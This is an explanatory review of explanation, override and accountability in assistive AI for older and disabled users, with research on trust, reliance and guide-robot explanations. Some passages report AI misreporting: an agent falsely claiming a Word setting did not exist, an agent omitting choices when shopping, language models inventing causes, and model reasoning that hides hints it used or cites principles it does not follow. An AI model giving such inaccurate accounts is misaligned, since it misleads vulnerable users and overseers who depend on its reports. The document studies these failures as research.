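# Explanations, user override and accountability in assistive AI for vulnerable users

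## What assistive AI does and why its users may be vulnerable

Assistive AI systems are devices and programs that do part of a daily task for someone who finds it hard or impossible to do alone. They bring food to a person's mouth, lead a blind person down a corridor, give reminders, dose medicine and fill in web forms. Older systems mostly waited for a command, but many newer ones act without one, often in a home where no nurse, engineer or relative is watching.

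Suppose an older man who lives alone is watching television when his voice assistant tells him to take his heart pill. *Tell Me Why, When, and How* (Mathur, Rahman and Desai, 2026) begins with a similar scene and the reply that earlier research on older people would lead us to expect: "Why are you telling me this now?" The reminder might come from a schedule he dictated earlier or from a sensor in the pill box, and he has reason to trust one more than the other. He may also want to know whether he can refuse and what happens if he does. The assistant might drop the matter, repeat the reminder every five minutes, or message his daughter. If the schedule is wrong and he takes a double dose, someone should be held accountable, but it is not obvious whether that should be the company that sold the speaker, the pharmacy that supplied the list, or the daughter who set it up.

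Designers usually address these questions with an explanation, a way to override the system and some form of accountability. How well that works depends a good deal on what the system does and who uses it.

### The main kinds of system

Engineers have built feeding robots since the 1970s. *Kiri-Spoon* (2025), a paper on a new utensil for such robots, reports that only two of the earlier devices, Obi and Neater Eater, are still on sale, and neither is widely used. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) describes a more flexible research system, designed with two men with quadriplegia (paralysis affecting all four limbs). The user selects a point on a live picture of the plate. The software proposes three outlines of the food at that point, the user accepts one, and the arm skewers the bite, finds the user's face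 and brings the fork to the mouth. The user can pause the arm, send it back or redirect it at any moment. The University of Washington reported in *Assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025) that the robot picked up main dishes about 80% of the time in a first trial outside the laboratory. One of the two men then used it at home for ten meals over five days. The default settings worked poorly in dim light and when he ate in bed, but he could adjust the controls, and he fed himself every meal.

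Guide robots do some of the work of guide dogs, which only about 2% of blind and visually impaired people can get, according to a figure cited in *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (Young, Lian and colleagues, 2026). The robot in that paper has four legs and a rigid harness handle. It plans a route on a map, detects obstacles with a camera and speaks phrases of at most eight words, such as "Chair on left, moving right". *From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026), a survey of navigation aids, describes a video study in which blind people walked a street with either a guide dog or a remotely operated robot dog. The travellers worked with their guides to get through the street rather than simply handing the job over.

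Proactive voice assistants speak without waiting for a question. They can draw on past conversations, wearable devices and sensors in the home. They offer reminders, health information, fall detection and emergency alerts.

Computer-use agents are AI programs that operate websites and applications on a person's behalf by reading the screen, clicking and typing. They appeal to blind people because a screen reader turns a page laid out for the eye into one long spoken list. In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave an agent to eight blind people for three weeks and collected 1,258 commands across 12 desktop applications. The agent, which ran on GPT-5, completed 52.5% of the commands. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5, so that figure will soon be out of date, though the kinds of mistake the agent made may persist for longer.

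Automated insulin delivery is the most intimate of these systems because it acts inside the body. A sensor under the skin measures the glucose level of a person with diabetes every few minutes, a program calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. Many such systems still require the wearer to announce meals, but between meals they work without commands.

### How much the system does alone

Engineers have long ranked machines by autonomy. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a simpler scale for AI agents, defining each level by the user's role. Assistive systems fit this scale roughly as follows.

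| Level | The user's role | An assistive example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: directs every action | A person steers a robot arm to the plate with a joystick |
| 2 | Collaborator: plans and acts together with the system | A person picks the bite and the arm fetches it |
| 3 | Consultant: gives preferences while the system leads | A shopping agent finds the products and asks which flavour |
| 4 | Approver: gives a go-ahead at set points of risk | A shopping agent works alone until the checkout page |
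| 5 | Observer: can only monitor | An insulin pump adjusts the dose overnight |

The levels do not fit every system neatly. A guide robot that chooses its own path to a destination the user has named falls somewhere between levels 2 and 3. A voice assistant that reminds a user to take a pill leaves the user to take it, but the same assistant works at level 5 if it detects a fall and calls an ambulance without being asked. Someone who sleeps while an insulin pump runs is not even monitoring it. From about level 3 upward, a system has high autonomy, meaning it chooses and carries out actions without a human command for each one.

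Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each step. So nobody has to accept a level 5 assistive system just because the underlying model is capable.

But the level also depends on the user, more than the scale allows for. Feng and colleagues place OpenAI's web agent, Operator, at level 2, where a user who sees the agent going wrong can take over the work. Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Morae* that existing agents are designed for users who can follow their actions by eye. A blind person can't do this, so a product that is at level 2 for a sighted user may in practice be at level 4 or 5 for a blind one, without anyone having chosen that level.

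### Vulnerability as a situation

In a field study by Peng and colleagues, a participant with little or no sight asked an agent to buy the cheapest sparkling water. Several products shared the lowest price, and the agent put one in the cart without mentioning that the others had different flavours or better ratings. In a more serious case, recorded by Kodandaram and colleagues, an agent asked to set custom margins in a Word document failed to find the setting and reported that no such option existed. A sighted user could glance at the menu and see that this was false, but a blind user would have to search the menus by ear, which is the work the agent was supposed to save.

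A vulnerable user is a person who, in a given situation, is less able than most to notice, resist or recover from a system's errors. The blind shopper has trouble noticing them, while a person with paralysis may have trouble resisting them. Nanavati and colleagues mounted their robot's emergency stop where its user could reach it, but a button that someone can reach from a wheelchair may be out of reach when they are in bed. A person with dementia may hear the warning that the stove is on, agree, and forget before reaching the kitchen.

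*Identifying and evaluating layers of vulnerability* (Luna, 2019) treats vulnerability as a set of layers, each a disposition that needs some condition to trigger it. For example, the list of mishaps that Nanavati and colleagues drew up for feeding robots includes voice control failing because of noise. A person with paralysis who commands a robot by voice may be safe in a quiet kitchen but unable to stop the same robot in a loud cafeteria. A designer can address this by adding a second control that does not rely on speech, which is a much more manageable task than "protecting the disabled".

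Some vulnerability comes from the help itself. *Vulnerability, ageism, and health* (Langmann, 2022) describes a classification by the philosopher Catriona Mackenzie and others. In it, inherent vulnerability comes from having a body, so everyone has it, while situational vulnerability comes from circumstances. Some situational vulnerability is pathogenic, which includes cases where an action meant to reduce vulnerability makes it worse. A pill reminder could do this if a man stops keeping track of his own doses because the assistant does it for him. When the assistant fails, he is less able to manage his doses than he was before he used it.

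Group membership still matters. In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue for judging situations first, but they keep group membership as one piece of evidence, known in advance, that can raise the level of protection. Children are their clearest case. A child whose idea of friendship is forming around a chatbot may show no sign of it in the conversation, so age is the only warning available. The paper is about chatbots that imitate emotional warmth, but its argument also applies to a robot arm or a shopping agent, perhaps more easily, since a designer can often test directly whether a given person can reach the button.

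They object to using the group label as the only trigger. It misses people whom no list covers, such as someone in the weeks after a divorce or a diagnosis, and it restricts listed people who face no special risk. Langmann describes how well-meaning medical staff come to see "vulnerable" older people as "frail", then as "unable to decide", and start deciding for them. Yet in an EU-wide survey, only about 45% of people aged 75 or over reported limitations in coping with everyday life. The label can also keep people out of the studies that would make products safe for them. Covid-19 vaccine trials, for example, under-represented older people, who stood to gain most from the vaccines. *Ethical challenges in global health-related stigma research* notes that once a stigmatised population counts as vulnerable, protecting it frequently means excluding it from research.

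In an assistive system, the same reflex could lead a manufacturer to lock the settings or hide the off switch for everyone above a certain age. Those users would lose their override because they had been labelled vulnerable. Some of them would rather take a risk than have it managed for them, and disability advocates call the claim to make that choice the dignity of risk.

### Explanation, override and accountability

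An explanation is the information a system gives a user about why it acted, what it relied on or what it will do next. It is faithful if it gives the actual cause of the action, not just a plausible one. An override is any act by which a person stops, changes, reverses or takes over what a system is doing. Accountability means that an identifiable party must answer for the system's conduct, and someone can make that party correct or pay for it. This usually calls for an event record, a stored and time-stamped account of what the system sensed, decided and did, and what people told it.

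Each of these is weak without the others. The person buying sparkling water may have been able to stop the agent, but had no reason to because the agent never mentioned the choice. The false report about Word's margins is a harder case, because the agent gave a wrong reason for stopping, and a user who believes it will not try again. Bad explanations can therefore prevent users from overriding an agent as effectively as silence can. They can also lead users to trust a system that does not warrant it, a danger that Starke, Gille and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* alongside the opposite mistake of "unwarranted distrust".

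An explanation helps little without an override. If the man with the heart pill learns that his reminder comes from last spring's schedule but can't correct the schedule, he will hear the same wrong reminder tomorrow.

Accountability requires a complete record and someone who can read it and act on it. Suppose an assistant reminds an older man to take a pill at 8:02, he answers at 8:03 that he has already taken it, and a second reminder at 8:04 leads him to take another. A pharmacist who sees his answer in the record can tell that the assistant repeated the reminder despite it, but if that entry is missing, the double dose looks like the man's own confusion. Even a complete record is no use if it sits on a company's server where neither he nor anyone acting for him can get it, or if whoever reads it has no power to order a change.

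An override can also work against its user. After an accident, a manufacturer that fitted a stop button can say that the user should have pressed it. That defence is fair only if the user could tell that something was wrong and reach the button in time, and both are especially doubtful for the people described here.

### What designers are told to provide

*Advancing Responsible Innovation in Agentic AI*, a literature survey by Chandra and Navneet (2025), gives a fair picture of current advice. It covers household AI that pursues goals with little human help, with a particular focus on older people, children and neurodivergent people (those whose ways of thinking or sensing differ from the majority's).

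Chandra and Navneet's recommendations are sensible but limited. Explanations should suit the listener, using plain words, speech or pictures, with an adjustable level of detail. People should consent to particular uses of data and particular actions instead of accepting everything at once. For instance, the system might ask just before it passes health information to a caregiver. Override controls should be "discoverable, understandable, and effective", with clear ways to stop, pause and undo. Chandra and Navneet also treat explanation and accountability as parts of a single principle, explicability, which means that people should be able to understand a system and find out who is responsible for what it does.

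An assistive AI system that pauses for input is slower and may tire its user. A preview of the planned steps gives the user more to take in, and a record of past steps is hard for non-experts to read. All of these problems are worse for someone with a failing memory or a slow means of typing.

Several of the patterns also seem to come from software that produces text, and they transfer poorly to assistive AI. One is "regenerate", which lets a user ask for a different output. This works for a paragraph but is no use once insulin is in the bloodstream. The survey also recommends that a human explicitly approve major decisions, such as those in an emergency, but a person who is unconscious after a fall cannot do so.

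Chandra and Navneet write that ethical guidelines and the EU's AI Act set out broad principles, but that "there aren't practical design patterns" for applying them in real household systems, and that studies of explanation and consent are "mostly theoretical". They offer their own list of patterns to help close that gap, but they did not test it with older people, children or anyone else. The work they leave to others includes standard measures for judging such systems, trials in real homes, and research on how vulnerable users' trust and reliance change over long use.

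## How trust, reliance and override are measured

Studies often use the word "trust" for different things, which makes their results hard to compare. In a study of a pill reminder, for example, the word may refer to whether an older man says he trusts the device, whether he takes a pill each time it prompts him, or whether he should have taken the pill.

Trust is an attitude, a user's willingness to depend on a system, so researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is what the user does, such as following the system's advice or letting it act. Reliance is appropriate if the user follows the system when it is right and not when it is wrong.

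Trust and reliance can differ. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who distrusts a bank adviser but follows the advice because it still looks like the best option. Someone who needs a robot's help to eat breakfast may have even less choice about relying on it.

Observing users' behaviour also doesn't show whether it was appropriate. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice. The most common measure, used in 16 of them, was how often the final decision was correct. That measure cannot distinguish a user who recognised good advice from one who already knew the answer.

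### Questionnaires

The most widely used questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000. A person rates 12 statements from 1 to 7. Seven are favourable, such as "The system is dependable", and five are unfavourable, such as "The system is deceptive". Researchers reverse the unfavourable scores, then average all 12.

McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025, *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*) first tested the trust scale on 540 people, who read short descriptions of systems such as a self-driving car or an assistant that recommends phone plans. People gave higher scores to systems portrayed as competent or honest. Statistical models that included the trust score explained at least 70% of the variation in whether people said they would use the system.

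But nobody in those studies used one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between scores on a different questionnaire and how often people followed the AI's advice, so the scores explained only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. The studies differ in other ways too, which makes the gap between 70% and 18% only a rough guide, but stated intentions seem to be a poor substitute for observing what people do.

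A high trust score is not always a good sign. In *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025), people who reported more trust used generative AI more often (a correlation of 0.44) but also reported stronger tendencies towards addiction (0.38).

McGrath and colleagues also produced a three-statement version for studies that need to measure trust repeatedly with little interruption to the task. The statements cover confidence, reliability and trust in general, but not integrity, meaning whether the system works fairly and towards the user's goals. Scores on the short version still differed between an honest phone-plan assistant and one that put sponsored plans first. Even so, the integrity statements seem worth keeping for a shopping agent whose user can't see which products it left out.

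Robot researchers have their own trust scales, which don't all measure the same thing. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) used two. People estimate what percentage of the time the robot was reliable on the first, and rate statements such as whether its movement made them uneasy on the second. A feeding arm that never drops food but swings quickly towards the face could score well on the first scale and badly on the second.

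Many researchers measure trust by adapting a scale or writing their own questions. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a study of robots that act without being asked, used four favourable statements from the Trust in Automation Scale to measure trust in robots generally, although the original scale is about a particular system. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (de Souza, Sousa and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 articles, ten of which never defined trust. Nine of the 34 measured trust with custom questions, seven used a validated scale, and another eight combined several kinds of measure.

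Researchers usually evaluate explanations with the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines satisfaction as how well users feel they understand the system. Users rate statements about whether an explanation has enough detail, seems complete, helps them towards their goals and lets them judge when to trust the system.

The evidence behind this scale is thin. Hoffman and colleagues had 35 people at a meeting of AI researchers judge whether the scale's statements were relevant. They then asked eight volunteers to rate good and deliberately bad explanations of systems such as cruise control. The good explanations scored higher, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

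A more basic problem is that people can feel they understand when they don't. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, had 189 people practise choosing the best age to claim a US state pension. Some received useful explanations, some received empty ones that added no information, and some received none. On a later test without help, people who had seen useful explanations made smaller errors than people who had seen empty ones, but the two groups reported equal satisfaction.

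Studies of assistive systems often also use two older questionnaires, NASA-TLX and the System Usability Scale. NASA-TLX measures workload. After a task, the person rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, and researchers combine the six ratings into a score from 0 to 100. The System Usability Scale has ten statements, half favourable and half unfavourable, which the person rates from 1 to 5. Each answer earns 0 to 4 points, and researchers multiply the total by 2.5 to get a score out of 100. This score is not a percentage, and an average product gets about 68.

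Workload and usability ratings are useful for finding out whether a device is tiring or confusing, but they reveal little about the user's control over it. Someone who sits still while a robotic arm feeds them could report almost no workload and excellent usability without knowing how to stop the arm.

All of these instruments also require a person to understand the statements and remember the experience, which may rule out some people with dementia. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes alternatives, including how long people take to decide, how readily they delegate, and bodily signals. Lower skin conductance, for example, tends to go with higher trust, but it is an indirect sign because a person may also be calm because they are drowsy or haven't noticed a fault.

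### Two ratios for appropriate reliance

Schemmer and colleagues measure appropriate reliance by asking for an answer twice, once before the AI gives its advice and once after. They set aside the cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because these show nothing about whom the person relied on. From the rest they calculate two ratios:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice in which the person switches to the correct answer.
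- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person holds firm.

AI reliance and self-reliance are both scored from 0 to 1, and a perfect user would score 1 on each. A user who accepts all advice scores 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance, while a user who ignores all advice gets the opposite scores.

In an invented example, a shopping assistant helps people with failing sight who have to limit their salt. Users say from memory which of two familiar meals has less salt, hear the assistant's advice, and answer again. One group hears only the advice, and the other also hears an explanation. Each group disagrees with the assistant 100 times.

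| Invented results | Advice only | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust score (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| First answer wrong, advice right: person switches | 20 of 50 (40%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| First answer right, advice wrong: person holds firm | 40 of 50 (80%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| Final answer right | 60 of 100 | 55 of 100 |

The explanation raised trust, and people followed the assistant in 55 disagreements instead of 30. But they ended up with fewer right answers, because the explanation also made bad advice more persuasive. Researchers who measured only trust and reliance would wrongly conclude that the explanation had helped.

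*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) reports a bird-identification experiment with 274 people. Average self-reliance was 88.8% without explanations and 72.7% with an explanation that combined example pictures and highlighted features. A single combined score can hide weak self-reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, but people did not override wrong advice more often (40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them).

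Higher trust seems to raise one ratio and lower the other. When Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were fake, those who trusted the AI more were more likely to switch to correct advice and less likely to resist wrong advice. The effects were small, but they suggest that raising trust alone won't make reliance more appropriate.

Whether a change in the ratios helps depends on how often each kind of case comes up. If the assistant in the invented example were right in 90 of the 100 disagreements and the ratios stayed the same, the explanation would now raise right answers from 44 to 59, but a user who accepted all the advice would get 90.

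Schemmer and colleagues therefore count reliance as appropriate overall only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. In the original example, both groups pass because the person and the assistant would each get 50 right alone. If the assistant were right 90 times, both groups would fail. This standard counts all mistakes equally, even though one salty meal matters less than a second dose of heart medicine. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* warns more generally against confusing how people rely on AI with how good their decisions are.

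The ratios are also less reliable when each person answers few questions. Casolin and colleagues asked each person 12, which left roughly three cases per person for each ratio, so a single answer could move someone's score by about a third. They calculated each person's score before averaging, because pooling all the cases gives people who start with many wrong answers extra weight in the AI-reliance figure. Anyone whose first answers all matched the AI's had no score, so the researchers gave them 50% on both ratios. This 50% is a convention, and a study should report how many people it affects.

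Asking participants to answer before they see the AI's advice also changes the task. Schemmer and colleagues note that people who have already committed to an answer may be less inclined to follow the AI. Self-reliance may therefore look better in an experiment than it would in a kitchen, where the assistant gives its advice before the user has decided.

### Testing an override

The two ratios assume that an AI advises and a person decides. A guide robot or an insulin pump acts, and its user may have no first answer to give. For these systems it makes more sense to test whether the user can prevent harm when something goes wrong. That takes three steps, and their probabilities multiply:

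chance of preventing harm = chance of noticing × chance of being able to act, having noticed × chance that the action comes in time

Suppose users notice 90% of dangerous faults, can operate the stop control in 80% of the cases they notice, and act in time in 70% of the cases where they operate it. The override then prevents harm in only about half of dangerous faults (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5), even though each rate sounds tolerable on its own.

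The formula also helps a designer decide what to fix. If users noticed every problem, the result would rise only to 0.56, whereas slowing the robot so that 90% of stops come in time would raise it to about 0.65.

To measure override, a tester has to stage faults. For example, a guide robot might unexpectedly head for a foam obstacle while an assistant stands by with a separate stop control. The tester records whether the user noticed the fault, whether they managed to operate their own stop control, and how much time was left. Asking people to press the button on request tests only whether they can operate it under ideal conditions.

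Users should count as noticing an error only if they realise that something is wrong. Hattab (2026), in *Human Agency, Causality, and the Human Computer Interface in High-Stakes Artificial Intelligence*, recalls the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its operators saw an error message, "Malfunction 54", but it was cryptic and they were used to frequent minor faults, so they carried on and gave further lethal doses.

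The same users should complete all three steps in the setting where they will use the system. If the 90% for noticing comes from sighted volunteers and the true figure for a blind user is 50%, the chance of preventing harm drops to 0.28. The test also needs runs without a fault, because someone who stops the robot every few seconds will prevent nearly all harm but never finish a task. Users' sense of control should be measured separately, because a person can feel in control of an arm that they could not stop in time.

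### Who takes part, and for how long

Researchers sometimes test navigation aids on sighted people wearing eye masks because they are easier to recruit than blind people. Such a test can show whether a robot bumps into chairs, but it is weak evidence about trust or override. Someone who has just put on a mask lacks a blind traveller's skill with a cane and practice in listening to traffic, and knows they can take the mask off. They may rely heavily on the robot because they feel helpless, or refuse to move at all.

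Storyboards, which show a system in pictures or short scenes, have a similar weakness. They are a cheap way to find out what people would want before anyone builds the device, but they don't test whether people can override it in use. A participant who says "I'd just tell it to stop" has not had to say so with a mouth full of food, to a microphone that may not pick it up.

In a single session, everything is also new to users, so they may be unusually alert or may struggle with controls they would master in a week. Researchers have to measure trust over months to see how it changes.

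The 22 experiments on appropriate reliance in the review by Raees and Papangelis had about 309 participants on average. But 20 of the experiments used lay people or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI. Studies with disabled people often have the right participants, but very few of them.

A system can pass a small number of tests and still have a high failure rate. One with a true failure rate of 26% would pass ten tests in a row about 5% of the time (0.74^10). So at 95% confidence, ten tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 26%. Showing that the rate is below 1% at the same confidence would take about 300 tests without a failure.

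The man who used the University of Washington's feeding robot at home fed himself at all ten meals, but by the same calculation as many as one meal in four could still fail. That estimate assumes the meals were independent and typical of later ones. They also all involved one man, who had helped to design the robot, so more tests with him would be little evidence of how well it works for anyone else. Similarly, the 1,258 commands in Kodandaram and colleagues' trial of a computer-use agent came from only eight people, so a problem that none of them had could affect up to 31% of users.

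### Whether trust is the right aim

Hattab argues that designers should aim for agency instead of trust, because people already tend to trust automated systems too much and a design that raises trust scores may make accidents more likely. Users have agency when they can form an intention, act on it, and see and understand what happened. Hattab would judge an interface by how safely and effectively the person and the AI reach their goal together. Raees and Papangelis argue that researchers should measure appropriate reliance directly, since people can report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

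People will not use help they do not trust. Li and colleagues point out that someone who doubts a self-driving feature may never switch it on, however good it is. An older woman who leaves her fall detector in a drawer gets no benefit from its accuracy or its well-designed cancel button. Researchers may underrate this problem. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 13 studies measured over-reliance and only eight measured under-reliance.

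This is a good reason to measure trust, but a weak one for trying to maximise it. Li and colleagues themselves want trust to match what the system can do. If people distrust a fall detector that works, a designer should find out why, but if the detector misses falls, the designer should fix it instead of trying to raise trust.

Continued use is a weaker sign of trust among people with few alternatives. A man who cannot lift a fork may distrust his feeding robot but use it anyway because his carer doesn't arrive until noon. In the company's figures, his daily use would look like trust, though he might be the user who could say the most about the robot's faults.

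Agency and good joint performance can also conflict. Hattab cites research in which AI improved people's results but left them worse at judging their own performance. In the salt example, when the assistant was right 90 times out of 100, users got the most right answers by accepting everything it told them, but this left them with no real part in the decision. Some people would accept that for salt but refuse it for what they eat or where they walk, so designers have to ask users which decisions they want to keep.

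## How an assistive system produces an explanation

To announce "Chair on left, moving right", a guide robot's software has to choose when to speak, gather facts about the chair and the route, put them into words and send them to a loudspeaker. A mistake at any stage can make the message late, useless or false, and a faulty message usually sounds as confident as a good one.

### From event to message

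A system can give explanations at set intervals, when something happens, or when someone asks. Failures are an obvious trigger, but a warning beforehand is often more useful than an explanation afterwards. Many robots run on a behaviour tree, a branching plan of checks and actions that the robot works through repeatedly. LeMasurier (2024) points out that a behaviour tree alone lets a robot explain a failure only after it occurs. Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025), in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, describe a refinement that adds checks on the plan's assumptions, so the robot can warn the user when one of them no longer holds. Someone being fed by a robot would rather hear that the bowl has moved before the arm sets off than after the soup has spilled on them.

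The facts in an explanation can come from sensors, from the planned route or schedule, or from the rules that chose the action. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) also describes robots that use logs and stored episodes of key events to answer questions about the past. The source also matters to the listener, as with the heart-pill reminder.

The simplest way to turn facts into words is a template, a sentence with gaps, such as "Turning [direction] to avoid [object]". A program fills the gaps, so the wording is predictable but stiff, and engineers have to write a new template for each kind of situation. The alternative is to give the facts to a language model with instructions on how to phrase them.

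The wording of an explanation depends on who will hear it. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) advise designers to decide who needs an explanation, what it should cover and how to deliver it. For example, after a guide robot clips a door frame, an engineer needs the sensor readings, an auditor needs to know how often such collisions happen, and the person holding the robot's handle needs to know where the door is.

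An explanation also has to arrive in time. Sotomi, Kodi and Arab (2025), in *Trust Through Transparency*, built a robot that photographs its surroundings, captions the picture, marks the parts that mattered most, and uses a language model to write a sentence that is spoken aloud. This process took 6 to 51 seconds, with an average of about 20. The robot's test runs lasted about 23 seconds, so a typical explanation would have arrived near the end of the journey. The hardware was cheap, and faster equipment would shorten the delay.

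### Why, why not and what next

Love and colleagues use the example of a robot that runs memory exercises. It shows a person a sequence of symbols, and the person repeats it from memory. Suppose the person gets it wrong and the robot ends the session.

A *why* explanation gives the cause of what the system did. Here, the robot ended the session because it rated the person's frustration at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. A *why-not* explanation gives the reason the system didn't do something else. The robot would have repeated the sequence if the score had been 0.7 or lower. A *what-next* explanation describes what is about to happen, such as a guide robot's "Turn left ahead".

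Why-not explanations help people correct a system because they show what would have to change. A caregiver who hears about the 0.7 limit can ask for a higher one, or object that the person was concentrating, not frustrated. What-next explanations matter most for an override because they come while the user can still stop the action.

The message "Chair on left, moving right" gives a reason and the robot's next movement. Participants in the study by Young and colleagues liked this combination because it prepared them for the movement. They also reported more trust once the robot had done what it announced.

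### How the guide robot builds its messages

A camera and an object detector on Young and colleagues' robot produce a list of nearby objects. For each object the list gives its type, its distance and how far left or right it is. A separate planner produces a list of waypoints, the positions and headings that the robot intends to pass through. The software joins the two lists into a context:

C<sub>t</sub> = {e<sub>t−W+1</sub>, …, e<sub>t</sub>} ∪ p<sub>t</sub>

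Here e<sub>t</sub> is the list of objects at time t, W is the number of recent camera frames, and p<sub>t</sub> is the list of waypoints. The context is everything the detector found in the last W frames, plus the current planned route. Using several frames helps because a detector may miss a chair in one frame and find it in the next.

The software turns this context into text and sends it to a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with instructions to reply as a robot guide dog in eight words or fewer. How often this happens depends on a simple division:

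seconds between messages = frames per message ÷ frames per second

At two frames per second, for instance, a system that uses four frames per message can produce a message every two seconds. The actual interval is longer because generating the text and speaking it aloud also take time. If a chair appears just after one message, the user will not hear about it until the next. With three seconds between messages, someone walking slowly, at one metre per second, would cover three metres before then.

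To test the system, Young and colleagues had 12 people follow the robot along a corridor with chairs and pedestrians. Two were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten were sighted and wore eye masks. Each person made six trips, one in each direction under each of three conditions, and filled in a questionnaire after every trip.

| Condition | Planned route included | Frames per message | Seconds between messages | Average satisfaction with explanations (1 to 5) |
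|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles only | No | 1 | 3 | 3.30 |
| Obstacles and route | Yes | 1 | 3 | 3.74 |
| Obstacles and route, more frequent | Yes | 4 | 2 | 3.26 |

The version that covered obstacles and route at the slower pace did best, and trust and satisfaction both differed across the three conditions overall. Because comparing three pairs of conditions raises the chance of a false positive, the researchers multiplied each pair's p-value by three. After this correction, the best-performing version was still significantly more satisfying than the more frequent version (p = 0.038). Its lead in trust over the more frequent version, 3.81 to 3.49, fell just short of significance (p = 0.063), as did its lead in satisfaction over the obstacles-only version (p = 0.069).

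Results for individual questionnaire items were also mixed. After a comparable correction, people still rated the winning explanations as more complete than those about obstacles only, and more useful than the frequent ones. Differences in ratings of sufficient detail, appropriate information and the robot's dependability were no longer statistically significant, and the p-value for dependability rose from 0.047 to 0.134.

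The evidence for including the route is therefore promising but weak, because only the comparison with the obstacles-only version isolates its effect. The more frequent version also used more camera frames, so it is hard to say that frequency alone put people off. The two blind or visually impaired participants did not report the overload that sighted participants described, so the best pace in this study may be best only for sighted people wearing eye masks.

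Young and colleagues also found that people who were more satisfied with the explanations trusted the robot more, with a correlation of 0.949 (1 is a perfect correlation). They conclude that improving explanations is critical for increasing trust, but the correlation could also arise if people who already trusted the robot rated its explanations more generously. Something else could also have affected both ratings. For example, some participants bumped into walls or support beams that the detector had missed, which could easily have lowered both. The questionnaires also overlap, since the trust questionnaire covers communication.

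A guide robot's performance may affect people's trust more than what it says. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a language model with a conventional planning program and found that people's trust depended mainly on whether the plans were correct. The language model's explanations helped people judge the plans more accurately but had little effect on trust. A proper test for a guide robot would keep its movements identical and change only its messages.

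### Fluent reasons and real causes

In the obstacles-only condition, the language model had no information about the route. One of the guide robot's messages was "Chairs detected left side, far away. Continue forward safely." The model could report the chairs, but it guessed at "continue forward" and embellished it with "safely."

Adding the route solves only part of this problem. The context then contains a chair on the left and a turn to the right, but nothing that connects them. The planner may have chosen the turn to avoid the chair or because the corridor bends. A language model will readily say that the chair caused the turn, whether or not it did.

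Sotomi and colleagues instructed their model to end each message with "a random suitable rerouting phrase of your choice", so the stated action did not come from the planner. Even so, 73% of the 30 students and staff who watched the robot agreed that its explanations helped them understand its decisions.

An explanation can be faithful without describing every calculation. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require a faithful explanation to state steps that the result depends on and to leave out no critical cause. They also look for sound reasoning, but a faithful explanation of a bad decision may have to describe bad reasoning.

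Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning is a true account of how it worked by slipping a hint into a question and checking whether the reasoning mentions using it. In 2025 experiments that Barez and colleagues summarise, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Both models are now old, and other researchers have warned that hint tests can exaggerate unfaithfulness. Even so, in a sample of 37 papers on autonomous robots, 14 treated a model's written reasoning as a true account, and their methods or safety arguments depended on that assumption.

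Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found more encouraging results by asking whether an explanation helps an observer predict what a model will do next. They showed other AI models a model's answer about, for example, a patient who might have heart disease. The observers then predicted its answer about a slightly different patient, with and without its explanation. The score is the share of the observers' errors that the explanation removes:

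score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the explanation has removed 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, for a score of 0.3. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, so the explanations were informative but left most of the errors in place.

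Depending on the model tested, about 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five observers wrongly predicted what the model would do. For instance, GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve a car away from four men and into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

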